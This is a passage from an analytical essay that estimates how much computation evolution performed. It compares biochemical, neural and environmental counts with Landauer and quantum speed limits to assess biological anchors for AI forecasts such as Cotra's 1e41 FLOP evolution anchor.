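Dividing the number of operations by the number of organisms that lived gives the average number of operations used to test one candidate, as long as both counts cover the same organisms.

Each division of a single-celled organism produces a new candidate for selection, so the number of divisions implies that about 1e40 candidates have lived in the whole biosphere. Baum's guess, which Palermo quotes, was 1e35 creatures. Cell divisions inside an animal mostly build and repair one body, but they hardly affect the total, because Landenmark and colleagues estimate that all animals together have about 1e26 cells, compared with 5e30 for prokaryotes.

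Baum's figure is a hundred-thousandth of that, which is reasonable if he meant only part of life. If we again assume that our ancestors belonged to one of a million equally successful microbial species, their share of 1e40 lives would be 1e34, within a factor of ten of his guess. But the 1e44 creatures in his 2008 paper can't be a count of living cells, because that is more than a thousand times what the carbon ceiling allows over the whole history of life.

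For the biosphere, Lloyd and Reilly's 1e50 to 1e52 operations divided by 1e40 lives gives 1e10 to 1e12 operations per life. A direct calculation for one bacterium agrees fairly well. An *E. coli* cell that divides once an hour uses about a trillionth of a watt, or 3.6e-9 joules per division. At one electron volt per operation, that is enough for about 2e10 operations.

Dividing the same total by Baum's 1e35 creatures instead raises the answer to between 1e15 and 1e17 operations per creature, which is more than any bacterium uses. The extra operations took place in all the other organisms alive at the same time, such as trees and microbes of other species. Someone who thinks human evolution needed all those organisms could defend the larger figure as the overhead per candidate, but it isn't the number of operations used to test one candidate.

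The number of operations per life also varies enormously around the average. With Winfield's inputs, a hominid used 4.65e10 joules by the age of 15. At one electron volt per operation, that is about 3e29 operations, as many as in 1e19 bacterial divisions, yet a count of lives gives the hominid and the bacterium equal weight.

Winfield's corrected energy total for our own lineage, 789 exajoules, converts in the same way to about 5e39 operations at one electron volt each. That is roughly ten orders of magnitude below the low end of Lloyd and Reilly's count. The gap comes from the difference between the energy totals for the lineage and the biosphere, so counting operations doesn't help settle which organisms the search needed.

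### Which operations belong to the search

Most of these operations are metabolism. Even with Mahoney's inputs, only 1 per cent of them copy DNA, and copying is the only step that can create a new candidate by miscopying a base. Most copies contain no new mutation. At one mutation per thousand genome copies, as in the flask of bacteria, 1e40 divisions would have produced around 1e37 mutations. Dividing Lloyd and Reilly's total by that number gives between 1e13 and 1e15 operations per mutation.

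There is still a good argument for counting all biochemical operations. A mutation that changes an enzyme affects the number of offspring only through the organism's chemistry, and natural selection has no easier way to test the mutation than letting the organism live. Yampolskiy quotes Shulman and Bostrom's observation that evaluating fitness is typically the most computationally demanding part of an evolutionary algorithm. On this view, metabolism is the fitness test, so an estimate that excludes it would leave out most of the computation.

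Landenmark and colleagues make a related case for counting identical DNA more than once. They mention the alternative of counting only the distinct functional genes in the biosphere, but prefer to count every base pair because even two clones interact with different neighbours and surroundings. They add that a species needs a minimum number of individuals to survive. Both points are fair for describing what the biosphere does, but weaker for measuring a search, because a million clones living in the same conditions mostly repeat one test. The repeats have some value, since luck decides many individual deaths, which makes a single life a noisy measure of fitness.

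One argument for counting only copies or lives is that the number of bond changes depends heavily on how finely one divides events. Lloyd and Reilly illustrate this with the human brain, where different ways of counting the same activity give very different totals. They count about 1e19 operations a second if each binding of a signalling molecule is an operation. Their inputs of 1e11 neurons, each with a thousand connections and firing ten times a second, give only 1e15 if each signal across a connection is an operation. If they count only the information in the neurons' firing patterns, they get a few times 1e12. Engineers face the same choice with computers and count arithmetic steps, although each step moves a great many electrons.

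A life is much easier to define, at least for organisms that don't split or bud, and it is the unit that computer scientists use when they analyse evolutionary algorithms. Yampolskiy quotes a survey of that field which measures an algorithm's performance by the number of fitness evaluations it makes before it first finds the best solution, since the other steps usually take too little computation to matter. Some theorists count only generations, reasoning that all the organisms alive at one time are tested in parallel. Yampolskiy also quotes Adi Livnat and Christos Papadimitriou, who estimate that there have been about 1e12 generations since life began. They ask what algorithm could have produced all of life in so few steps, and point out that a phone's processor performs more steps than that in an hour.

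The number of lives is a better measure of the size of the search than the number of biochemical operations, and about 1e40 lives is a usable estimate for the biosphere. Each life is a test, and the operations are better understood as the computation used in each test. The two should be counted separately because a better method for choosing the next candidate would reduce the number of tests, while shorter tests would reduce the operations in each.

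Combining everything into one total can also lead to bad comparisons with computers. Mahoney put the world's computing power at about 1e20 operations a second and assumed it would grow tenfold every five years, so he expected people to have "something this powerful" by about 2080. Thirteen tenfold increases from 2015 do give 1e33 operations a second, which matches the biosphere's rate in his count. But at that rate, 1e50 operations would take another three billion years. Finishing in one year would require computers about 3 billion times faster still, a speed they would not reach until the late 2120s at the same growth rate.

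Lloyd and Reilly compare life's 1e50 operations with the 1e14 to 1e15 bits of text used to train large language models, but operations and bits of text are different kinds of quantity. They call the information processed during natural selection the "training set" of natural intelligence. A training set is data, though, and a computer can perform vastly more operations than its data has bits. A like-for-like comparison would match life's operations with the arithmetic done in training, or the text with the information organisms received from their surroundings.

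Nobody knows how many FLOP are equivalent to one biochemical operation. A simulation of every atom in an *E. coli* cell would track about 1e11 atoms in steps of about two femtoseconds (2e-15 seconds). At a thousand FLOP per atom per step, simulating one hour of the cell's life would take about 2e32 FLOP, or 1e22 FLOP for each of the cell's 2e10 biochemical operations in that hour. A program that already contained each mutation's effect on growth, like the one for the flask of bacteria, would need only a few FLOP for the same hour. Simulating the 1e50 operations could therefore take far more or far fewer than 1e50 FLOP.

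## Count neural computation and decide what to do about the environment

In a rerun of evolution aimed only at intelligence, testing the candidate brains would probably take most of the computation. Several authors have therefore counted only nervous system activity, measured in FLOP. Their totals range from about 1e41 to 1e51, and most of that spread comes from disagreement about how much computation it takes to simulate one neuron. These totals leave out the animals' environment. Including it would add almost nothing or multiply the total by tens of millions, depending on how many animals can share a simulated world.

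### From animals to neurons

Counting only animals with nervous systems greatly reduces the number of organisms. About 1e19 insects are alive today, compared with more than 1e30 prokaryotes. But testing an ape takes much more computation than testing a fruit fly. Shulman and Bostrom argued that a fitness test for intelligence plausibly has to simulate how a brain develops, learns and thinks, so they counted neurons instead of animals.

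Shulman and Bostrom started with insects, which dominate animal life on land. A fruit fly has about 1e5 neurons, an ant 250,000 and a honeybee just under a million, while many smaller insects may have only a few thousand. They assumed that every insect has as many neurons as a fruit fly, which they meant as a high estimate, and got a total of 1e24. They then multiplied by ten to allow for birds, reptiles, mammals and copepods (tiny aquatic crustaceans), to get 1e25. Humans had less than a ten-millionth of these neurons before agriculture, when there were fewer than 10 million people with under 1e11 neurons each.

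The cost of simulating a neuron depends on the level of detail. The table applies four levels to 1e25 neurons over a billion years, with the costs rounded to powers of ten:

| Model of the neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | Rate for a one-year run (FLOP/s) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 1e34 to 1e35 | 3e41 to 3e42 |
| Extremely simple single neuron | 1e3 | 1e37 | 3e44 |
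| Hodgkin-Huxley (electrically realistic) | 1e6 | 1e40 | 3e47 |
| Neuron divided into many compartments | 1e9 to 1e10 | 1e43 to 1e44 | 3e50 to 3e51 |

The rates in the third column are a billion times the rate needed to simulate all the neurons in real time, because the computer has to simulate a billion years in one year.

Shulman and Bostrom estimate that a one-year run would need 1e31 to 1e44 FLOP/s. The upper figure follows from their inputs, but the lower one should be 1e34. They may have subtracted the three orders of magnitude for abstract models twice. With this correction, the year's total is 3e41 to 3e51 FLOP, instead of 3e38 to 3e51.

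The error matters for their argument. They say that computers had recently taken about 6.7 years to become ten times more powerful, so a century would bring about fifteen tenfold increases. Starting from the 1e16 FLOP/s of the best supercomputer of their day, that gives 1e31, which matches the low end they printed. Yet they conclude that a century of progress would not close the gap. They are right if the low end is corrected to 1e34, but only by a factor of a thousand, and they concede that more hardware or a longer run could add a few orders of magnitude.

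They also assume that today's number of neurons existed for the whole billion years. Insects have existed for less than half that time, and the first animals with neurons were probably much rarer than animals are now. But if the average was a tenth of today's number, the total would fall by one order of magnitude, which is small compared with the ten orders of magnitude between the neuron models.

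### The evolution anchor

The best-known figure, 1e41 FLOP, comes from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), which estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), defined as software with at least as profound an impact on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Epoch AI summarises her framework as treating computation as a key bottleneck to AI progress. Cotra used six reference points from biology, which *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later retrospective, describes as intuitively compelling guesses. One of them, the evolution anchor, received 10 per cent of the weight in her forecast.

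The hypothesis behind it is that training will take about as much computation as all animal brains performed between the first neurons and modern humans. The reasoning is that human designs and training methods should be about as efficient as natural selection. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, quotes the derivation in full. It has three inputs:

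1e16 seconds × 1e21 animals × 1e4 FLOP/s per animal = 1e41 FLOP

The time runs from when animals split from other complex life, which Cotra put at about 600 million years ago. That is 1.9e16 seconds, which she rounded down to 1e16.

To set the other two inputs, the average ancestor's brain computation and population size, Cotra compared the smallest nervous systems with the largest. Estimates of the number of nematodes, small worms such as *C. elegans*, run from 1e20 to 1e22. At 1e4 FLOP/s each, 1e21 nematodes perform 1e25 FLOP/s. Seven billion humans at 1e15 FLOP/s each perform nearly as much, 7e24 FLOP/s. But there were far fewer humans for almost all of our history, while the number of tiny animals has probably stayed about the same. Cotra concluded that the average ancestor was tiny and used the nematode figures for both inputs.

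Changing one input at a time shows which of them matters most:

| Input | Cotra's value | Alternative values | Resulting total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 1e16 seconds | 1.9e16 to 3.2e16 seconds (600 million to 1 billion years) | 2e41 to 3e41 |
| Animals alive at once | 1e21 | 1e20 to 1e22 | 1e40 to 1e42 |
| FLOP/s per animal | 1e4 | 3e2 to 3e12 (302 neurons at 1 to 1e10 FLOP/s each) | 3e39 to 3e49 |

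The computation needed to simulate the animal's brain has by far the largest effect. Cotra's 1e4 FLOP/s comes to about 33 FLOP/s for each of the worm's 302 neurons, while her human figure comes to about 10,000 per neuron. The two figures are much closer per connection, because a human neuron has many more connections. *C. elegans* has roughly 7,000 connections and a human brain has 1e14 to 1e15, so both figures come to between 1 and 10 FLOP/s per connection.

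The human figure has better support than the worm's. In a report published by the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, Joe Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain. If he is right, matching the brain's abilities doesn't require the most detailed neuron models, which would put a human brain at 1e20 FLOP/s or more, at least a hundred thousand times his figure. But he assumed that the right software already existed, and he said it may be very hard to create. A rerun of evolution has to find that software, and natural selection may have used details of real neurons that a simple model omits.

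Cotra also left out most of the animals between worms and people. A fruit fly's brain has about 50 million connections. At 1 FLOP/s per connection, 1e19 insects with such brains would perform 5e26 FLOP/s, fifty times as much as her nematodes. Many insects have far smaller brains, so the true factor is probably lower, but 1e41 is still probably too low for all animal brains. Simulating Shulman and Bostrom's 1e25 neurons at Carlsmith's rate of 10,000 FLOP/s each gives 3e45 FLOP, though most of those neurons belong to insects, which have fewer connections per neuron than people do. A range of 1e41 to 1e45 FLOP therefore seems reasonable for neural computation across the biosphere.

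### Whose brains the anchor counts

Cotra's anchor is a count for the whole biosphere, with nematodes standing in for the rest, although her description of "our ancestors" performing 1e25 FLOP every second sounds like a lineage count. The 1e21 figure is an estimate of all the nematodes alive today, which belong to many species and are not our ancestors.

A lineage count comes out much lower. Suppose that our ancestors were one of a million equally successful species of small animals. Their share of the anchor would be 1e35 FLOP. The last six million years could outweigh even that. With 10 million hominids alive at any time, each with a modern human's brain, the sum is:

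1e7 hominids × 1e15 FLOP/s × 1.9e14 seconds = 1.9e36 FLOP

This is generous, since early hominids had brains about a third the size of ours. With Winfield's population of 1,000, the same calculation gives only 1.9e32. Whether hominids account for most of the lineage's neural computation therefore depends on how many of them there were.

*Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* gives alternative estimates based on generations and population size. It puts "full sapiens evolution", with a hundred thousand generations of a million individuals, at 1e35 to 1e39 FLOP, a range that includes the total for 10 million hominids. It puts the evolution of mammals, with a million generations of a billion individuals, at 1e39 to 1e43 FLOP. Both estimates assume at least 1e24 FLOP per life, which a human brain performs in about thirty years at Carlsmith's rate. That is far too much for a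 mouse-sized mammal that reproduces within months. Such an animal, with about 70 million neurons and ten weeks to reproduce, would need about 4e18 FLOP, so the same million billion lives would need about 4e33 FLOP.

So a lineage count of neural computation is probably below 1e37, at least four orders of magnitude less than the anchor. As with energy, whether to use the lineage count depends on whether the search needed the other animals. Predators, prey and rivals left out of the count of brains are still part of the environment.

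### Adding a world for the brains to live in

A neuron's activity depends partly on what the animal senses, so a rerun has to compute the surroundings as well. Sempere illustrates this objection with AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Running AlphaGo requires keeping track of the board as well as running the network that chooses the moves. Alexey Guzey, who reviewed Sempere's post, added that counting only the neurons probably reduces the computation by orders of magnitude, but that nobody can predict how those neurons will fire without computing the environment.

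Jennifer Lin raised a similar objection in a review of Cotra's report. According to *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023), she thinks a rerun of evolution needs three things besides the brains' own activity: an environment as complex as the Earth's over the course of evolution; a way to connect brains to it, such as simulated bodies with senses and limbs; and a space of possible brain designs that includes the ones evolution explored. Lin doubted that the environment would slow progress in AI, given how good virtual reality already is, but she thought it could take a significant share of the computation.

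Her point about the space of designs applies even if simulating the environment takes no computation. A count of neural computation includes testing brains, but it assumes there is already a way to encode them so that small mutations often produce another working brain. Animals inherited such an encoding from earlier evolution, and Baum starts the count before nervous systems for much the same reason. Lin suggested using the computation needed to check every design in the space as an upper limit. But nobody knows how to specify the space, because brains combine forward and feedback connections in complicated ways and rewire themselves during life.

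The computation needed to simulate the environment is easier to estimate, at least for particular worlds. Sempere's low-end example is Minecraft, a video game set in a landscape made of blocks, which needs hardware capable of about 5e11 FLOP/s. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that running one such world for 1e16 seconds takes 5e27 FLOP. (They describe 1e16 seconds as a billion years, but a billion years is 3.2e16 seconds, which would take 1.6e28 FLOP.) For a more realistic world, they based their estimate on a computer that simulates the Earth's atmosphere and got 4e29 FLOP.

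That second figure assumes the weather computer runs at full power for the whole period, but it simulates weather much faster than real time. The computer took 1,518 seconds and about 4e16 FLOP to simulate one day, which is 4.6e11 FLOP per simulated second, slightly less than for Minecraft. Simulating the atmosphere for 1e16 seconds would also take about 5e27 FLOP. But a global weather model divides the air into cells kilometres across, so it contains nothing an animal could eat, climb or hide behind.

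Both worlds are negligible next to 1e41 FLOP, provided that all the animals share one copy. Giving each animal its own copy has the opposite result:

5e11 FLOP/s × 1e21 animals × 1e16 seconds = 5e48 FLOP

This is fifty million times the anchor. A commenter on Sempere's post worked out an intermediate case. If the brains take 1e25 FLOP/s, adding 4e24 FLOP/s for the environment would hardly change the total. Spread over the Earth's 5e14 square metres, the environment's share is nearly 1e12 FLOP/s for every 10-by-10-metre square, roughly what a high-end graphics card delivers.

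| Arrangement | Cost of the environment (FLOP) | Compared with the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| One Minecraft-grade world for all animals | 5e27 | 5e-14 of it |
| One graphics card per 10-metre square | 5e40 | half |
| One Minecraft-grade world per nematode | 5e48 | 50 million times |

Misha Yagudin told Sempere that an extra 10 per cent would be within the precision of the model, while a factor of 10^10 would be a disaster. The three arrangements span most of that range, even though simulation quality is nearly the same in all three.

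None of the three options is clearly right. A single Minecraft world could not hold 1e21 animals, because the game computes only the area around its few players. A private world for every worm is wasteful, since neighbouring worms share the same soil. The graphics cards seem more sensible, but each square would contain about 200 million nematodes, leaving about 5,000 FLOP/s for each one's surroundings. That might be enough to track a few chemical concentrations near the worm's head, but hardly enough for the soil, the bacteria it eats and the other worms. Sempere also replied that animals and objects cross from one square to the next, so the computers would have to keep the squares consistent. Splitting the work between machines gets harder as the animals affect one another more.

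The objection is much weaker for animals with large brains. Simulating a nematode's own Minecraft world takes fifty million times as much computation as simulating its nervous system, while a human's world takes a two-thousandth as much as the brain. At 10,000 FLOP/s per neuron, brain and world take equal computation at about 50 million neurons, slightly fewer than a mouse has. The commenter who proposed the graphics cards also thought that the worms don't matter much, and suggested one card for each human-sized creature instead. But nearly all of the anchor's 1e41 FLOP comes from worms. If their neurons are worth counting, the worms presumably also need surroundings in which those neurons do something useful.

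### Atom by atom

The blogger Meandering Moose went further and argued that there is no good reason to single out neurons. During a person's life, brain activity makes the brain more capable, so it makes sense to count that activity as training. But evolution changes DNA, and an animal's thinking affects later generations only through its survival and reproduction. The same is true of its heart and gut. On this view, a true upper bound has to cover everything down to the molecules.

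Ahuja and Schmidt set out the resulting sum:

1e10 people × 1e28 atoms × 1e6 for other life and the environment = 1e44 atoms

1e44 atoms × 1 FLOP/s per atom × 1e16 seconds = 1e60 FLOP

The blogger's own total was 1e70, which Ahuja and Schmidt call a probable typo. Even 1e60 is fifteen orders of magnitude above another estimate they review, Ege Erdil's 1e45, which was derived from the energy the Earth receives.

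Two of the inputs are arbitrary. The first is the factor of a million for other life and the environment, which the blogger doesn't explain. All living things together contain a few times 1e41 atoms, the atmosphere about 2e44 and the oceans about 1e47. The estimate's 1e44 atoms are therefore several hundred times the number in living things, about half the number in the atmosphere and a thousandth of the number in the oceans. Counting only living matter would lower the total to about 3e57, and counting the oceans would raise it to 1e63.

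The estimate of computation per atom is further off. The blogger chose one FLOP per second for the sake of argument and said that it was probably much too low. The simulation of an *E. coli* cell described earlier used a thousand FLOP per atom for every two femtoseconds, or 5e17 FLOP per second. At that rate, the total for 1e44 atoms would be 5e77 FLOP instead of 1e60. Ahuja and Schmidt add that the computation grows faster than the number of atoms if the method includes the interactions between all of them. The figure of 1e60 therefore illustrates how large the numbers become if a programmer has to reproduce the physics that nature already provides, but it is neither an upper bound nor a best guess.

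The argument behind the figure is better than the figure itself. It is right about the history, since natural selection tested whole organisms, but it is less convincing about a rerun. An engineer looking for a brain could give every candidate the same simple body and never simulate digestion, because the engineer isn't trying to design a gut. Some bodily detail may still matter. Simple organisms and immune systems solve difficult problems without neurons, and a rerun that omits such abilities has to replace whatever they contributed.

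### Whether a simple world would be enough

The main reply to the environment objection is that a search for intelligence doesn't need to simulate the natural environment. In 2012 Shulman and Bostrom noted that AI programs already often developed in very abstract settings, such as theorem-proving in symbolic mathematics and tournaments of simple games. They thought it unlikely that the best environment for evolving intelligence is the one that copies nature most closely. A designed environment could favour abstract reasoning over quick instinctive reactions or excellent eyesight. They also thought an adequate test might take far fewer operations than simulating everything an animal's brain does in its natural lifespan, which would reduce the computation needed for the brains as well as the environment.

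Cotra's report also considers how much computation the environment would need. Programs that played video games at the time used roughly as much computation as the games themselves, and Cotra saw no reason why the games' share would have to grow. She expected running the AI to take most of the computation, though she wasn't certain. If training needed several intelligent agents to interact, she thought they could probably all be copies of the same model.

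Others in the discussion of Sempere's post pointed to training data, which records a complex world that nobody has to simulate. But a program that learns only from recordings can't push something to see whether it falls, as an animal can. It depends on someone else having pushed it. AlphaGo used both recordings and interaction. It learned first from the games of human experts, then by playing against itself, and its successor skipped the human games. The opponents supplied most of the complexity, and they took no more computation than running another copy of the program. But copies of one program may be a poor substitute for thousands of species adapting to one another, which Winfield thinks is the source of complexity.

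Shulman and Bostrom mention that simulated animals could also interact with the real world through robot bodies. That would remove the need to simulate physics, but robots can't operate faster than real time, so a billion years of trials would need an enormous number of robots working in parallel.

The replies are strong if the question is how someone might build an intelligent machine. They are weaker as a defence of the anchor as an upper bound, because the anchor's appeal is that this much computation has already produced intelligence once, in a real world with oceans, weather and millions of other species. Ahuja and Schmidt ran into this difficulty when they spent about fifteen hours looking for the least detailed world that could produce intelligence. They couldn't find a reliable estimate, and they noticed that a smaller world with fewer animals would no longer be anchored to what evolution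 needed.

Cotra's 1e41 FLOP is therefore likely to be too high if simple worlds are enough, because an engineer who can simplify the world can probably also do without most of the 1e21 worms. But if the world has to be rich enough to challenge every animal in it, simulating the environment could take more computation than simulating the brains, which would make 1e41 too low by an amount that nobody has managed to estimate.

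## Test the estimate against physical limits

Physical limits provide a check on these totals that doesn't depend on a neuron model or on what counts as a biochemical operation. A system must release a minimum amount of heat when it erases information, and its energy limits how fast it can change from one state to another. These limits rule out some published totals. The energy available to animals also suggests that the top of the range for neural computation, 1e45 FLOP, is about ten times too high.

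### The least heat for erasing a bit

The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the heat limit in 1961. We can derive it by imagining a box that holds a single gas molecule. The box stores a 0 if the molecule is in the left half and a 1 if it is in the right half. Erasing the bit means making sure the molecule ends up in the left half, wherever it started.

1. Let the molecule move freely through the whole box.
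2. Push a piston in slowly from the right until only the left half remains. The molecule keeps hitting the piston, so the push takes work. Halving the volume available to one molecule at temperature T takes kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38e-23 joules per kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.69.
3. The molecule is no warmer than before, so all of that work has left the box as heat.

At 300 kelvin, about the temperature of a warm room, the Landauer limit is 1.38e-23 × 300 × 0.69, or about 2.9e-21 joules per bit erased. A better device can't get below this limit, because erasing a bit turns two equally likely states into one. That lowers the device's entropy (roughly, a measure of how many states it might be in) by k ln 2, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the entropy of the surroundings to rise by at least as much.

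The limit applies only to steps that lose information. Switching a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0 loses nothing, because repeating the step undoes it. An AND operation, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, loses information if the computer discards the inputs, because three different pairs of inputs give a 0. *Computational capacity of life in relation to the universe* (Kurian, 2025) explains that any computation can in principle run entirely on reversible steps if it uses enough extra ones, but that any real device will lose track of some details and release heat.

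The limit is also proportional to temperature, so erasing a bit at 3 kelvin takes a hundredth of the energy needed at 300 kelvin. This limit applies to a bit that was equally likely to be 0 or 1. *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells* (Kempes, Wolpert and colleagues, 2017) gives the general rule that the minimum work equals kT times the fall in entropy. Resetting a bit that has only a 1% chance of being 1 therefore takes a minimum of about a twelfth as much work.

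### Two ceilings for the history of life

Dividing an energy supply by the Landauer limit gives the largest number of bits that anything using that supply could have erased. The Earth absorbs about 1.2e17 watts of sunlight after reflection, and life captures 1e14 to 1e15 watts through photosynthesis. Four billion years contain about 1.3e17 seconds, so at 300 kelvin the ceilings are:

| Energy counted | Total energy (joules) | Most bits erased |
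|---|---|---|
| All absorbed sunlight | 1.5e34 | 5e54 |
| Photosynthesis at 1e15 watts | 1.3e32 | 4e52 |
| Photosynthesis at 1e14 watts | 1.3e31 | 4e51 |

Lloyd and Reilly's entire range of 1e50 to 1e52 biochemical operations fits under the photosynthesis ceiling. This was almost guaranteed, because they divided the same power by bond energies about 6 to 56 times the Landauer limit. Their estimate could have exceeded the ceiling only if they had counted much weaker bonds, such as the weakest van der Waals attractions, whose energy of about 0.01 electron volts is below the limit of 0.018. Bonds that weak don't violate the Landauer limit, because forming a bond isn't the same as erasing a bit.

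The gene-reading rate from Landenmark and colleagues exceeds even the sunlight limit. It implies 2e56 bases over four billion years. Choosing each base from a random mix of four erases two bits, so the total is 4e56 bits, about 80 times as many as all the absorbed sunlight could erase. The earlier energy check used the energy that cells actually need to add a base, so it left open whether a more efficient enzyme could make the rate possible. The sunlight limit rules out the rate for any enzyme, however efficient.

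Another estimate, by the physicist Victor Gorshkov, puts life's processing power at 1e35 bits a second. According to *Life's Energy and Information* (Makarieva, Nefiodov and Li, 2020), he started from the rate of photosynthesis and assumed that life computes at the greatest possible efficiency, about kT per bit. Over four billion years, his rate gives 1.3e52 bits, in the middle of the range for the photosynthesis ceiling. The agreement isn't independent evidence for either number, because Gorshkov's figure is also a ceiling based on photosynthesis.

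He justified it by counting each time an excited molecule dropped to its ground state during photosynthesis as one processed bit, because he considered these events genetically programmed. Photosynthesis captures 2,800 terawatts of light, or about 8e33 photons a second, so each photon would have to set off about a dozen such drops. More fundamentally, Makarieva and colleagues point out that a cell makes a virus's proteins by the same process as its own, and that printing a book takes the same energy whatever its text. Energy can therefore be used to put a limit on how much information life processes, but not to estimate how much of that information is useful.

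### The quantum speed limit

Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a physical system needs a minimum time to change into a state that is fully distinguishable from the one it was in:

shortest time = h ÷ (4 × E)

Here h is Planck's constant, 6.6e-34 joule-seconds, and E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level. One joule therefore allows at most 6e33 changes a second. This limit depends on the energy a system contains, which the system can reuse from step to step, whereas Landauer's limit concerns energy that leaves as heat.

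Kurian used the theorem to argue that biologists have greatly underestimated how much computation life has performed. He began with a conventional figure of about 1e40 operations, which counts only animals' neurons, at up to a thousand operations a second each. His inputs give about 1e25 operations a second for all animals, the same rate as Cotra's evolution anchor. Over 600 million years that comes to 2e41 operations, about 20 times the figure he began with.

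His much larger figure, 1e60, comes from protein fibres that help cells keep their shape. These fibres contain many copies of tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light. Kurian's group found that the tryptophans in a fibre can share a single photon and release it faster than one of them could alone, even at room temperature. From the lifetimes of these shared states he derived a top speed of about 1e13 operations a second per fibre. The Margolus-Levitin limit for the energy of one ultraviolet photon is about 4e15. He then multiplied:

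4.65e17 grams of carbon in plants, animals, fungi and other eukaryotes ÷ 1e-9 grams per cell × 100 fibres per cell × 1e13 operations a second = 5e41 operations a second

Over the age of the Earth this gives 7e58 operations, which he reports as about 1e60. The rounded figure matches his conjecture that life's total is the square root of the 1e120 operations that the observable universe could have performed.

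Lloyd and Reilly mistakenly object that Kurian's upper bound of 1e60 operations assumes that life devotes its entire mass-energy, the E in E = mc², to computation. That assumption would be absurd, since organisms get their energy from chemistry, and it would give a much higher bound. The 550 billion tonnes of carbon in living things have a mass-energy of about 5e31 joules, which at the Margolus-Levitin limit would allow about 4e82 operations over the history of life. Lloyd and Reilly also attribute Kurian's lower figure to the fibres, when it comes from neurons.

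A better objection concerns heat. At the Landauer limit, the power that photosynthesis captures could erase about 1e35 bits a second, so no more than one in five million of Kurian's operations could be irreversible. He calculates that a human brain with all its fibres running at full speed would release up to 1e5 watts just from removing errors. He calls this sustainable because the brain would take more than 30 years to use up 0.1 per cent of its mass-energy. But a brain runs on about 20 watts of food energy and can't burn its own mass, so Lloyd and Reilly's complaint fits this passage much better than the 1e60. Kurian's experiments measured how the fibres emit light, which is far from showing that cells compute with it. His 1e60 is best read as what the fibres' physics might permit, without an energy supply to support it.

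### How close cells come to the limit

A ceiling is more informative if real cells work near it. Kempes and colleagues compared the energy used by several cellular processes with the least energy physically needed to do the same job. A cell building a protein picks each amino acid from 20 kinds, so the minimum is kT ln 20 per amino acid. For DNA, which has four bases, the minimum is kT ln 4 per base.

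| Process | Energy used (joules) | Minimum (joules) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding an amino acid to a protein | 3.2e-19 | 1.2e-20 | 26 |
| Copying a DNA base | 9.5e-19 | 5.7e-21 | 165 |
| Signalling across a synapse | | | 1e5 to 1e8 |
| One bit operation on a supercomputer of the time | 5.3e-13 | 2.9e-21 | 2e8 |

Part of the gap between the two molecular processes may come from what the calculation includes. The figure for DNA assumes 12 molecules of ATP, the cell's energy carrier, per base. Joining the base to the strand takes the energy of only two, and counting only those would make the ratio 28, very close to the ratio for proteins. The ratios also depend on how one counts the possible starting arrangements. For example, if every amino acid in the pool is treated as distinguishable, the ratio for proteins falls to 16.

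Whole cells are less energy-efficient than their best parts. The smallest bacteria devote most of their protein-making to replacing damaged molecules, so each amino acid that contributes to growth takes over ten times as much energy as in the largest bacteria. Kempes and colleagues caution that these results don't prove natural selection favoured energy-efficient computation, since most chemical processes that could do the same job might be about as efficient.

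They also estimated that the whole biosphere adds 1.9e30 amino acids to proteins and copies 2.5e29 DNA bases a second, assuming that all bacteria grow as slowly as the slowest known ones. At that rate, life would have copied about 3e46 bases over four billion years, which is within a factor of about three of the 1e46 estimated earlier by a different method, from limits on the carbon supply. Adding amino acids is life's best-understood computation and is efficient at each step, but it would erase only about 8e30 bits a second, one part in 12,000 of what the captured energy would allow.

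An organism also computes when it responds to its surroundings. *The free energy requirements of biological organisms; implications for evolution* (Wolpert, 2018) derives the minimum free energy (energy available to do work) that an organism needs to turn what it senses into an action. A more precise response takes more energy. If an organism has eight equally likely responses and must settle on exactly one, it has to erase three bits. If either of two responses would do, it can leave the choice between them to chance and erase only two bits.

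Wolpert therefore expects selection to favour behaviour that is as noisy as possible wherever precision doesn't help reproduction. He also shows that a process tuned to waste no energy in one environment will waste some in another. A population needs at least the minimum energy for each of its members, so the sunlight reaching the Earth limits how fast the biosphere, or a human civilisation that stays on the surface, can compute. Evolution didn't perform all the computation that this energy would permit, because some of it wouldn't have helped any organism reproduce.

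### From sunlight to 1e45 FLOP

Ege Erdil went further and converted the Earth's energy supply into FLOP. His derivation, as Ahuja and Schmidt set it out, starts with 4e24 joules a year, which is the sunlight the Earth absorbs. He divided this by the Landauer limit at 3 kelvin, about the temperature of deep space, and then made four reductions:

| Reason for the reduction | Divide by | What remains per year |
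|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 1e47 bit erasures |
| One FLOP takes many bit erasures | 100 to 1,000 | 1e44 to 1e45 FLOP |
| Real systems work far above the Landauer limit | 1e4 to 1e5 | 1e39 to 1e41 FLOP |
| Most of the energy doesn't go into evolution | 100 to 1,000 | 1e36 to 1e39 FLOP |
| Life works at about 300 kelvin | 100 | 1e34 to 1e37 FLOP |

Erdil settled on 1e36 FLOP a year, or 1e45 FLOP over a billion years. The range in the last row runs from 1e43 to 1e46 FLOP.

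The final reduction corrects the initial choice of 3 kelvin. A computer in deep space might erase bits with as little energy as that temperature allows, but a cell can't. In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Erdil gives the limit for the Earth as 1e47 bit erasures a year and lists only some of the reductions, so a reader could easily mistake this 3-kelvin figure for a realistic limit. At 300 kelvin, the limit is 1.4e45 erasures a year.

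The other reductions are guesses of varying quality. Photosynthesis turns about 1/430 of the absorbed sunlight into energy that organisms can use, which supports dividing by 100 to 1,000. The allowance for inefficiency lies between the ratios for proteins and synapses, so it is probably too small if we count only brains. 1e45 may be high enough to be safe, as Erdil thought, but it isn't a physical limit. With the temperature corrected and no other reductions, the ceiling for a billion years of sunlight is 1.4e54 bit erasures.

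It is also unclear what kind of computation the 1e45 FLOP represents. Ahuja and Schmidt concluded that it covers all neural activity plus a large surplus, but they couldn't decide whether decay, extinction or the loss of a gene from a population should count as information processing.

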